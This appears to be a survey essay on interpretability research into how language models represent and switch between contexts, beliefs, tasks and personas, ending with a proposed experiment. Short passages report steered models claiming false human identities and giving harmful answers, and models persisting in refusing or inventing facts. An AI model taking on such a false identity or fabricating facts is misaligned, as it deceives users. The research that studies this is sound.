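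As it reads, the model gives each character, object and drink a code for whether it came first or second. It copies the codes for Carla and the cup to the position of the word *coffee*, where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same codes to the end of the question as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the code for "second drink". A second lookup then retrieves the word *coffee*.

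To check this, the researchers wrote another story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that the right answer was *tea*, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activation at the end of this story's question into the same position in the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered *tea*. Between layers 34 and 52 it answered *beer*, which is wrong in both stories. At that stage, the copied activation apparently meant "first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story.

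Bob's and Carla's beliefs therefore share one format, with small codes to tell them apart. If the text says that Bob can see Carla, a further lookup adds Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs. Steele and colleagues found that models encode these inferred beliefs in much the same way as beliefs the text states directly. In base models, directions trained on one kind of belief controlled the other kind with 74–97% of their usual effect.

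The lookups also suggest that the model re-reads a context when it needs it to answer a question, instead of keeping the contents in a permanent store. In texts with two objects, Steele and colleagues found that a probe at the last mention of one object could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The information needed for an answer can therefore remain at the earlier words, and the model's current activation need not be in a region for paintings or for Carla's beliefs.

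Changing what a model reports doesn't guarantee that its reasoning changes too, which complicates the idea of a switch. In one experiment, researchers taught models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. On Qwen, swapping one set of directions changed the reported colour every time but never the recipient. Swapping another set always changed the recipient and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was weaker on Falcon3, where the first set also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. The two sets needn't be two copies of the colour, because earlier layers might already have worked out the recipient and stored it in the activation. The experiment used only one context, so it remains unclear whether a model could report from one context while reasoning from another.

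### Context or memory

Many interventions switch a model between answering from the prompt and answering from facts stored in its weights. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England" and told them either to rely on it or to ignore it. In a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model fine-tuned on this task, replacing the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch which source the model answered from. The answer from the prompt became likely only after layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

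The researchers then learned a single direction u in layer 16 and set the activation's value along it to a fixed number c:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

With the instruction removed from the prompt, c = 6 made the model follow the false statement and c = −6 made it use its stored knowledge. The model gave both answers correctly for 83% of test items, compared with 95% when it received the instruction. Steering along the same direction gave 73% in the version without the extra training, so the extra training had not created the direction from scratch. Gemma and Mistral models had similar directions.

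A single number that works for many facts selects a source of information and needn't identify any particular world, as a tag would. It may also be less general than it seems, because the directions Shih and colleagues found had little effect on a different task. The main results use only the two settings, so they don't show whether a value near 0 would produce hesitation, a mixture of answers or an abrupt change.

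### Mixing tasks

Experiments with *task vectors* provide more evidence about intermediate settings. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) discovered these vectors independently, according to *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025). To make one, researchers average the activations at the arrows over many prompts like "hot → cold, tall → short, big →". When they add this average to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model gives the opposite of the new word.

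*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the early interpretation that the vector encodes the task itself, independently of the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) instead proposes that the vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt and works like one representative example. If so, inserting it would be more like adding an example to the prompt than selecting a stored world.

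*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) inserted mixtures of two task vectors into Llama-3 8B. The model gave some probability to the answers for both tasks, but the probabilities followed the mixture's proportions less closely than when the prompt mixed examples of both tasks. Irrelevant answers also became more likely, as they did on the straight paths between weekdays.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, made the comparison exact by training small networks on known sources. These were biased dice, linear equations and Markov chains, in which each token's probability depends on the token before it. In most layers, they could approximate an activation by

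h ≈ μ + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν

where μ is the average activation, θ_k is the task vector for source k, and ν depends on the current token. The weights β_k add up to 1 and closely followed the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the sources. Once the network has identified the source, only one weight is left, and the expression becomes a shared code plus a tag.

When the researchers replaced the weights with random ones, the network's predictions moved towards the matching mixture of the sources' predictions. For the dice, the KL divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Intermediate settings therefore give intermediate predictions here. But a mixture of predictions isn't necessarily a prediction about an intermediate world. If the context leaves open whether a cup is blue or green, a network divides the probability between those two words and doesn't predict turquoise.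 With dice, one toss can't distinguish the two cases, because uncertainty between two dice gives the same forecast as certainty about a third die halfway between them.

The tag formula fitted the Markov chains less well in layers nearer the output. Yan and colleagues measured what share of the variation explained by source and token came from their combination, which the formula leaves out. This share was at most 2% in the first three of six layers, but 42% and 51% in the last two. There, the code for a token depended heavily on the source, as the separate-regions view would predict. This makes sense because a token has different consequences in different chains. The same network can therefore use a shared code with a tag in one layer and more source-specific codes in another.

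They also found that networks trained on three common sources and many rare ones handled unseen sources using directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. For dice and Markov chains, removing the task-vector directions eliminated all the benefit of context for the common sources but only 12–13% of it for new ones. Removing a different set of directions eliminated 96–100% of the benefit for new sources and at most 4% for the common ones. The two sets of directions occupy largely separate parts of activation space, but they seem to correspond to two methods of prediction, recognizing a source and estimating its statistics, more than to models of two different worlds.

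### Moving between characters

A character is a richer context than a colour or a task. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer the same 240 questions as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these averages. The main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the models' default assistant was near the reviewer and consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average for the default assistant and the average for the other characters.

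They then steered the models away from the assistant by different amounts. In one example, they told Qwen 3 32B to be a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it said it was Qwen, a language model. With moderate steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and said, "I pray to the god of the code".

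With more steering, models took on another identity in a larger share of answers, so the change was gradual on average. But the intermediate setting produced a human programmer, which is a different character from the mystic at the extreme setting and not a halfway point between assistant and mystic. Different characters seem to lie at different points along the way, which fits a continuous space better than a two-position switch. However, a language model sorted each answer into one of a few categories, so the shares don't show how often a single answer combined two characters.

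The mystical style might also arise because strong steering pushes activations outside their normal range. Another intervention, *activation capping*, avoids this problem by raising an activation's value along the axis to a normal minimum only when it falls below that minimum. This reduced harmful and bizarre answers without making the models less capable, which suggests that the axis matters within the normal range too.

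The experiments measured identity, style and harmful behaviour, but didn't test whether each character has its own facts about the world. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Llama's internal representation of truth changed little when it played Darwin, so a direction that moves a model from one character to another may change the speaker while most of the facts stay the same. The effect of such directions can also depend on the conversation, as it did with the factuality directions that inverted in Gemma.

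### Why control is not proof of use

A direction can control a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use it to choose that answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activations along a direction can change the answer by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", a route to the output that the model wasn't using. Wu and colleagues dispute this reading, but the general problem doesn't depend on it.

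Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The number a is 2 higher in texts about a painting than in texts about reality, but it doesn't affect the output. The number b is the same in both kinds of text, and each unit increase in b raises the output score by 2. Copying the whole activation from a painting text into a reality text has no effect, because b doesn't change. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2 is (1, 1). But copying only that component raises b by 1 and the score by 2, although the model never used b to distinguish paintings from reality.

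Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that learned directions often have larger effects than the whole activation. When the effects are small enough to add up, swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w gives the output's sensitivity to each number. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping everything. In the two-number example, the other diagonal has an effect of −2, which cancels the first one. A training method that rewards large effects will select d and leave out the direction that cancels it.

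They tested this at 18,221 combinations of layer and text position in six small models. At 16,489 of them, swapping along a direction learned by distributed alignment search changed the output significantly more than swapping the whole activation did. At a verb in one film review, swapping the whole activation had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while swapping along the learned direction had 86%. When they trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the whole activation, rather than to have the largest possible effect, most of the difference disappeared.

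This matters for the cup experiments because Steele and colleagues also trained their directions to make the new answer as probable as possible. Comparing them with random directions doesn't solve the problem, because the random ones weren't trained. Success in other contexts doesn't fully solve it either, since a route to the output could be available in all of them. The failure of the hand-built directions is another reason for caution. In most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, a simple difference of averages had nearly the same effect as the whole activation, so we would expect it to work if the model relied strongly on the swapped information at that point.

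Steele and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by removing the learned directions during an otherwise normal run. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to 0%, and on questions about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than the swaps alone, but it isn't conclusive. In the two-number example, removing the diagonal direction from the activation (2, 0) gives (1, −1). This would also change the output, even though the model never used b to distinguish the contexts.

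This objection applies less to the evidence for lookups, because Prakash and colleagues got the same results when they copied whole activations, which requires no learned directions. It also applies less to the Assistant Axis, which is a difference of averages and was not trained to maximize an effect. For the cup, the most useful test would be to copy the whole activation at the end of a question about a differently coloured painting into a question about reality. If the model then reported the painted colour from its own text, something in the activation it normally computes would be selecting the context. Researchers could then check whether the learned directions have a larger effect than the whole activation or the same one.

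## How models change as context accumulates

The three layouts also differ in how activations should move during a switch: from one region to another, gradually through a continuous space, or along only the few directions of a tag. Researchers can observe this movement most clearly by inventing a small world, describing it in a prompt, and measuring the activations as the description gets longer.

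### Familiar words on an invented map

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 common words, such as *apple* and *bird*, at random on a 4 × 4 grid. The prompt was a random walk on this grid, as in the later experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, and Llama-3.1-8B had to continue it. The words had no obvious connection in meaning, so any trace of the grid in the activations had to come from the prompt. The paper also used a honeycomb of 30 words and a ring of ten, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours.

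To see how the model arranged the words, the researchers averaged its activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk got longer, the plot came to resemble the grid, most clearly in the deeper layers. On one ring, *apple* and *orange* were closer together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the invented ring.

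Park and colleagues measured how well the activations matched the map with the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the invented map and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It would also be low if all words had the same activation, so they repeated the calculation with rescaled activations that rule this out, and got similar but noisier curves. In all five models they tested, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly.

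They call this a sudden reorganization, but "sudden" describes the predictions better than the activations, whose energy fell over a range of context lengths. Even the accuracy curve bends rather than jumps, going from a slow rise to a fast one. They located the bend on a logarithmic scale of context length, which makes even steady growth look flat at first and steep later.

On larger grids the bend came later, and its position grew as a power of the grid's size. Park and colleagues suggest an analogy with percolation, in which randomly added links eventually join many small clusters into one large network. Similarly, the model might not find the overall layout until the steps in its context connect most of the words. They acknowledge that the analogy is loose. It fits the grid poorly because the steps of a single random walk always form one connected piece. A simpler explanation for the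 scaling is that a walk takes longer to cover a larger grid.

One experiment tested what happens to strong meanings the model had already learned by placing the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual weekday loop stayed in the two directions of greatest variation in the model's representations, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. As examples accumulated, the model's predictions first followed the calendar, then mostly stopped following it, and eventually followed the scrambled order.

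The model therefore added the new arrangement of the weekdays along directions that the old one doesn't use, rather than moving the weekdays from one to the other, and its predictions came to follow the new one. This resembles the separate blocks that an ideal predictor keeps for different sources, except that an ideal predictor's block shrinks as its source becomes less likely. The calendar loop stayed intact after the predictions stopped following it, perhaps because the model still needs it to tell the days apart.

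### A map or a by-product of copying?

A much simpler process could solve the same task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) describes groups of attention heads that follow the rule "if B came after A earlier in the text, predict B when A comes up again". In a random walk, any word that has followed A is one of A's neighbours, so this rule always produces a legal step. Disabling these heads made the model's predictions substantially worse.

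Arditi proposes that the map could be a by-product of mixing each word's activation with those of its neighbours, and recreated it from random vectors with a single round of mixing. On a ring, if each word's vector is replaced by the average of its own and its two neighbours' vectors, the averages for adjacent words have two of their three vectors in common, those for words two places apart have one, and those for words further apart have none. Plotted along their two main directions, the averaged vectors form the ring in the right order, even though each average used only a word and its immediate neighbours. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, also reproduced the original map and tries to reconcile the two accounts.

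Park and colleagues had considered copying too. With n words in random order, the chance that a particular word has appeared at least once in l tokens is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

which for a ring of 50 words is already 64% after 50 tokens. Llama's accuracy did not follow this curve, or a similar one that requires two appearances. But both curves assume that copying becomes perfect after a fixed number of sightings, whereas real attention heads may get better at it gradually.

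*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations by alternating between walks on a grid and walks on a ring every 100 tokens in one prompt. When both maps used the same 16 words in equal shares, the words' average activations contained both maps, in perpendicular directions. The paper argues that copying would have produced a single blend. But if the two arrangements are unrelated, a blend of neighbours from both could still show each map along its own directions. The averages may also combine activations from grid and ring stretches, in which case the model could be alternating between the maps, with no single activation containing both.

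Kowalyshyn and colleagues also added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the last token of ring prompts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The added vector would be a tag if it selects which map the model uses, but it may work partly by favouring words in the middle of the grid, which have more neighbours than words in the corners. It also had much less effect on grid steps that the ring prompt had never shown. They conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the map together.

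### Maps that models don't use

If the map is only a by-product, a model may be unable to use it for other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo-2-13B. The models usually continued a walk correctly when their own reply began with it. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and the reply had to give the next word, although their activations matched the map about equally well in both cases.

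Only an instruction and some formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The copying rule would explain why they did so much damage. The last token before the answer was now a formatting token that had never appeared in the walk, so it had no earlier neighbour to copy.

In a harder task, *adaptive world modeling*, the prompt gave the walk and then a few examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two places below", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40%, though for a one-step rule, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the models could learn the rules. But the words' activations matched the map less well in the examples than in the walk.

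GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they were given the coordinates. All of these models are from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Lepori and colleagues argue that an unused map is not a world model. It can be one under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because a simple function can read the layout from the activations. Whether it is a *causal* world model depends on the task. Park and colleagues shifted the last word's activation along three directions to another word's position. On the grid, this made a neighbour of that other word the top prediction in 68% of cases, compared with 17% without the shift. The map, or something that varies with it, therefore affects how the model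 continues the walk. There is no comparable evidence for the rule task.

Switching means using different facts, so the model has switched for one task but not the other. This fits poorly with the idea that enough context moves a model into a region with its own world, because the map should be available there for any question about that world. The map may instead stay with the tokens of the walk, so that later tokens can use it only if attention retrieves it. The lookups that Prakash and colleagues traced in stories about beliefs work in much the same way.

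### Different mechanisms for different contexts

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* suggests that different changes of context don't all produce the same kind of internal change. In it, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between successive steps in the path that Gemma 2 27B's activations take from token to token. A straighter path makes it easier to predict the next activation by extending the line. Ordinary text produced much straighter paths in the middle layers than shuffled text did. For walks on a 6 × 6 grid, the paths became straighter as the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and their straightness correlated closely with the model's scores for legal next words (r = 0.99 across five lengths).

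They also tested whether the model could go beyond copying. Each place on a hidden 4 × 4 grid had four words with related meanings, and the walk showed one of the four at random. The researchers chose certain pairs of words from neighbouring places and never showed them next to each other in the prompt. The model still favoured these pairs later, though less than pairs it had seen. Exact copying can't explain this, but a looser kind could if it treats words with related meanings, such as two animals, much alike.

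The pattern did not hold for question-and-answer examples. In prompts that paired countries with capitals, more examples straightened the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not the path through the answers. In riddles, the path through the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues compare the model to a Swiss Army knife, with different tools for different contexts.

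They made no interventions, and a one-word answer provides only a short path to measure, but their proposal fits the results on task vectors. A long walk may rearrange the activations of individual words, while a list of examples may mainly add a vector for the task. In that case, evidence from one kind of prompt about how activations are laid out may not apply to the other.

### Smooth evidence and sudden behaviour

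A model's behaviour can change much faster than evidence accumulates in its prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked chat models whether they would make statements typical of, for example, a psychopath. The prompt first gave up to 128 similar questions, each with the answer such a person would give. A few examples hardly affected the models' answers, but over a fairly short range of further examples the models took on the persona.

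They explain this with a sum of log-odds. Let o be the odds of the persona against the model's usual behaviour, N the number of examples, and m the strength of a steering vector for the persona. Then

ln o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of an answer in character is o/(1 + o). The constant b gives the log-odds at the start, which are negative for a persona that the model normally avoids. The constant a sets the effect of steering, while γ and α, which is between 0 and 1, set the effect of the examples. In the calculation with two coins, each toss added a fixed amount. Here each example adds less than the one before, which would be right for an ideal predictor if the examples partly repeated one another.

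For illustration, let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and suppose that steering adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% | 27% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

The log-odds rise fastest over the first nine examples, when the probability has barely moved. Most of the visible change comes between 16 and 64 examples, although the log-odds are rising more slowly by then. The persona becomes the more likely one at

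N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 36 examples without steering and 16 with it.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five personas. For steering strengths they left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The predicted and observed values of N* had a correlation of 0.97. They also tested Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. The formula no longer held for very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

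The good fit is only indirect evidence that something inside the model changes smoothly, because the log-odds were inferred from the model's answers and the curve was fitted to averages over many prompts. If the model jumped on each prompt, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still be a smooth S-curve. Steering provides better evidence, because adding the same vector shifted the log-odds by about the same amount regardless of the number of examples. As with the earlier choice between *blue* and *green*, the model's answers can change suddenly without a border between regions.

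### Into a context and back

The formula depends only on the number of examples, not their order, so it can't represent a region that is hard to leave once the model has entered it. Testing for such a region requires moving a model into a context and then back out.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds a group of scared creatures and rescues them. The model's ratings moved from a positive area to a negative one and back along a fairly smooth path. Its activations, recorded without asking about emotions, did the same. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a shorter account of the same work, describes concepts as points or regions in a space where distance reflects similarity. Regions in this sense are parts of a continuous space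 and are not closed off from each other.

The return doesn't rule out persistence, because the rescue doesn't repeat the events of the fall in reverse, and nobody knows how quickly the ratings should have recovered. The ratings also concern mood rather than contradictory facts, and the smooth paths come from a plotting method that can distort distances.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour persists from one reply to the next in simulated conversations. They recorded whether each reply showed a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request, inventing a fact or giving in to the user's opinion. They then estimated the probability that the behaviour continues in the next reply and the probability that its absence continues, and added the two. If history makes no difference, the sum is 1. The sum averaged 1.31 across three open models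 and was almost 1.6 for refusals. When the behaviour changed, the activations turned on average only 77% of the way from the direction typical of one state to the direction typical of the other. The researchers call this a geometric trap.

Much of the effect probably comes from the questions. Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, so a request that deserves a refusal often followed another. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared, although the directions stayed about as far apart. When they kept the question fixed in Llama and varied only the preceding behaviour, the sum was between 1.03 and 1.20. An ideal predictor would also show some persistence, because one refusal is evidence that the speaker tends to refuse. The questions may also explain the incomplete turn. Behaviour probably changes most often on borderline questions, whose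 activations could lie between the two typical directions regardless of what came before.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model returns to its original behaviour when its context is changed back. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 built up 50 memory items under an edited description of itself. When the original description was restored, the agent's behaviour stayed nearly as far from normal as before. But the memories were still in the prompt, and the paper acknowledges that changing the description back may itself have altered the answers. Gemma's margin for chakra questions recovered only partly after a correction, but there too the old text was still in the context.

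No published experiment seems to have moved a large language model from one context to another and back, and compared its lag in each direction with an ideal predictor's. An experiment could use two rings, A and B, that arrange the same 16 words so that no two words are neighbours on both. The prompt would start with a long random walk over these words, from which the model could learn both rings. At each step, the walk would move to a neighbour on the current ring half the time and jump to a random word otherwise, so that no single step is enough to identify the ring. Before each step, the current ring would switch with a small probability h.

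An ideal predictor that knows the rings would update the odds o of A against B by

o′ = [(1 − h)o + h] / [(1 − h) + ho] × P_A(step)/P_B(step)

The part before the multiplication sign allows for a change of ring, and the ratio after it adds the new step's evidence. A move between neighbours on A multiplies the odds by nine, a move between neighbours on B divides them by nine, and any other step counts equally for both. With h = 0.01, two moves along B are just enough to make B more likely, even after a long run along A. With h = 0, the lag would grow with the length of the run along A, as it did for the coins.

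The test prompts would then go from A to B and back to A, or from B to A and back to B. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) provides a suitable measure, the area between the path out and the path back. The persistence in that study came from a memory the researchers had added to the agent, so it isn't evidence about language models themselves. An ideal predictor's paths would also enclose some area, so only the excess would count as evidence.

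Nobody knows what value of h a language model assumes, and a model that assumes a very small h would look much like one stuck in a region. Researchers could distinguish the two with a long neutral stretch of only jumps between words that are neighbours on neither ring. During this stretch, an ideal predictor with h = 0.01 loses half of its preference for the old ring about every 34 steps. After 200 steps, its forecast is almost the same whether it came from A or from B. Researchers could estimate a language model's h from how quickly it changes rings on ordinary evidence, then calculate how quickly its preference should fade.

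If the preference lasts much longer than that, something is keeping the model in its earlier state. The researchers could then repeat the neutral stretch while blocking attention to everything before it, to rule out the influence of the old text. If the preference remains, they could compare how the model represents a word's position on the ring after A and after B, to distinguish a separate region from a tag.
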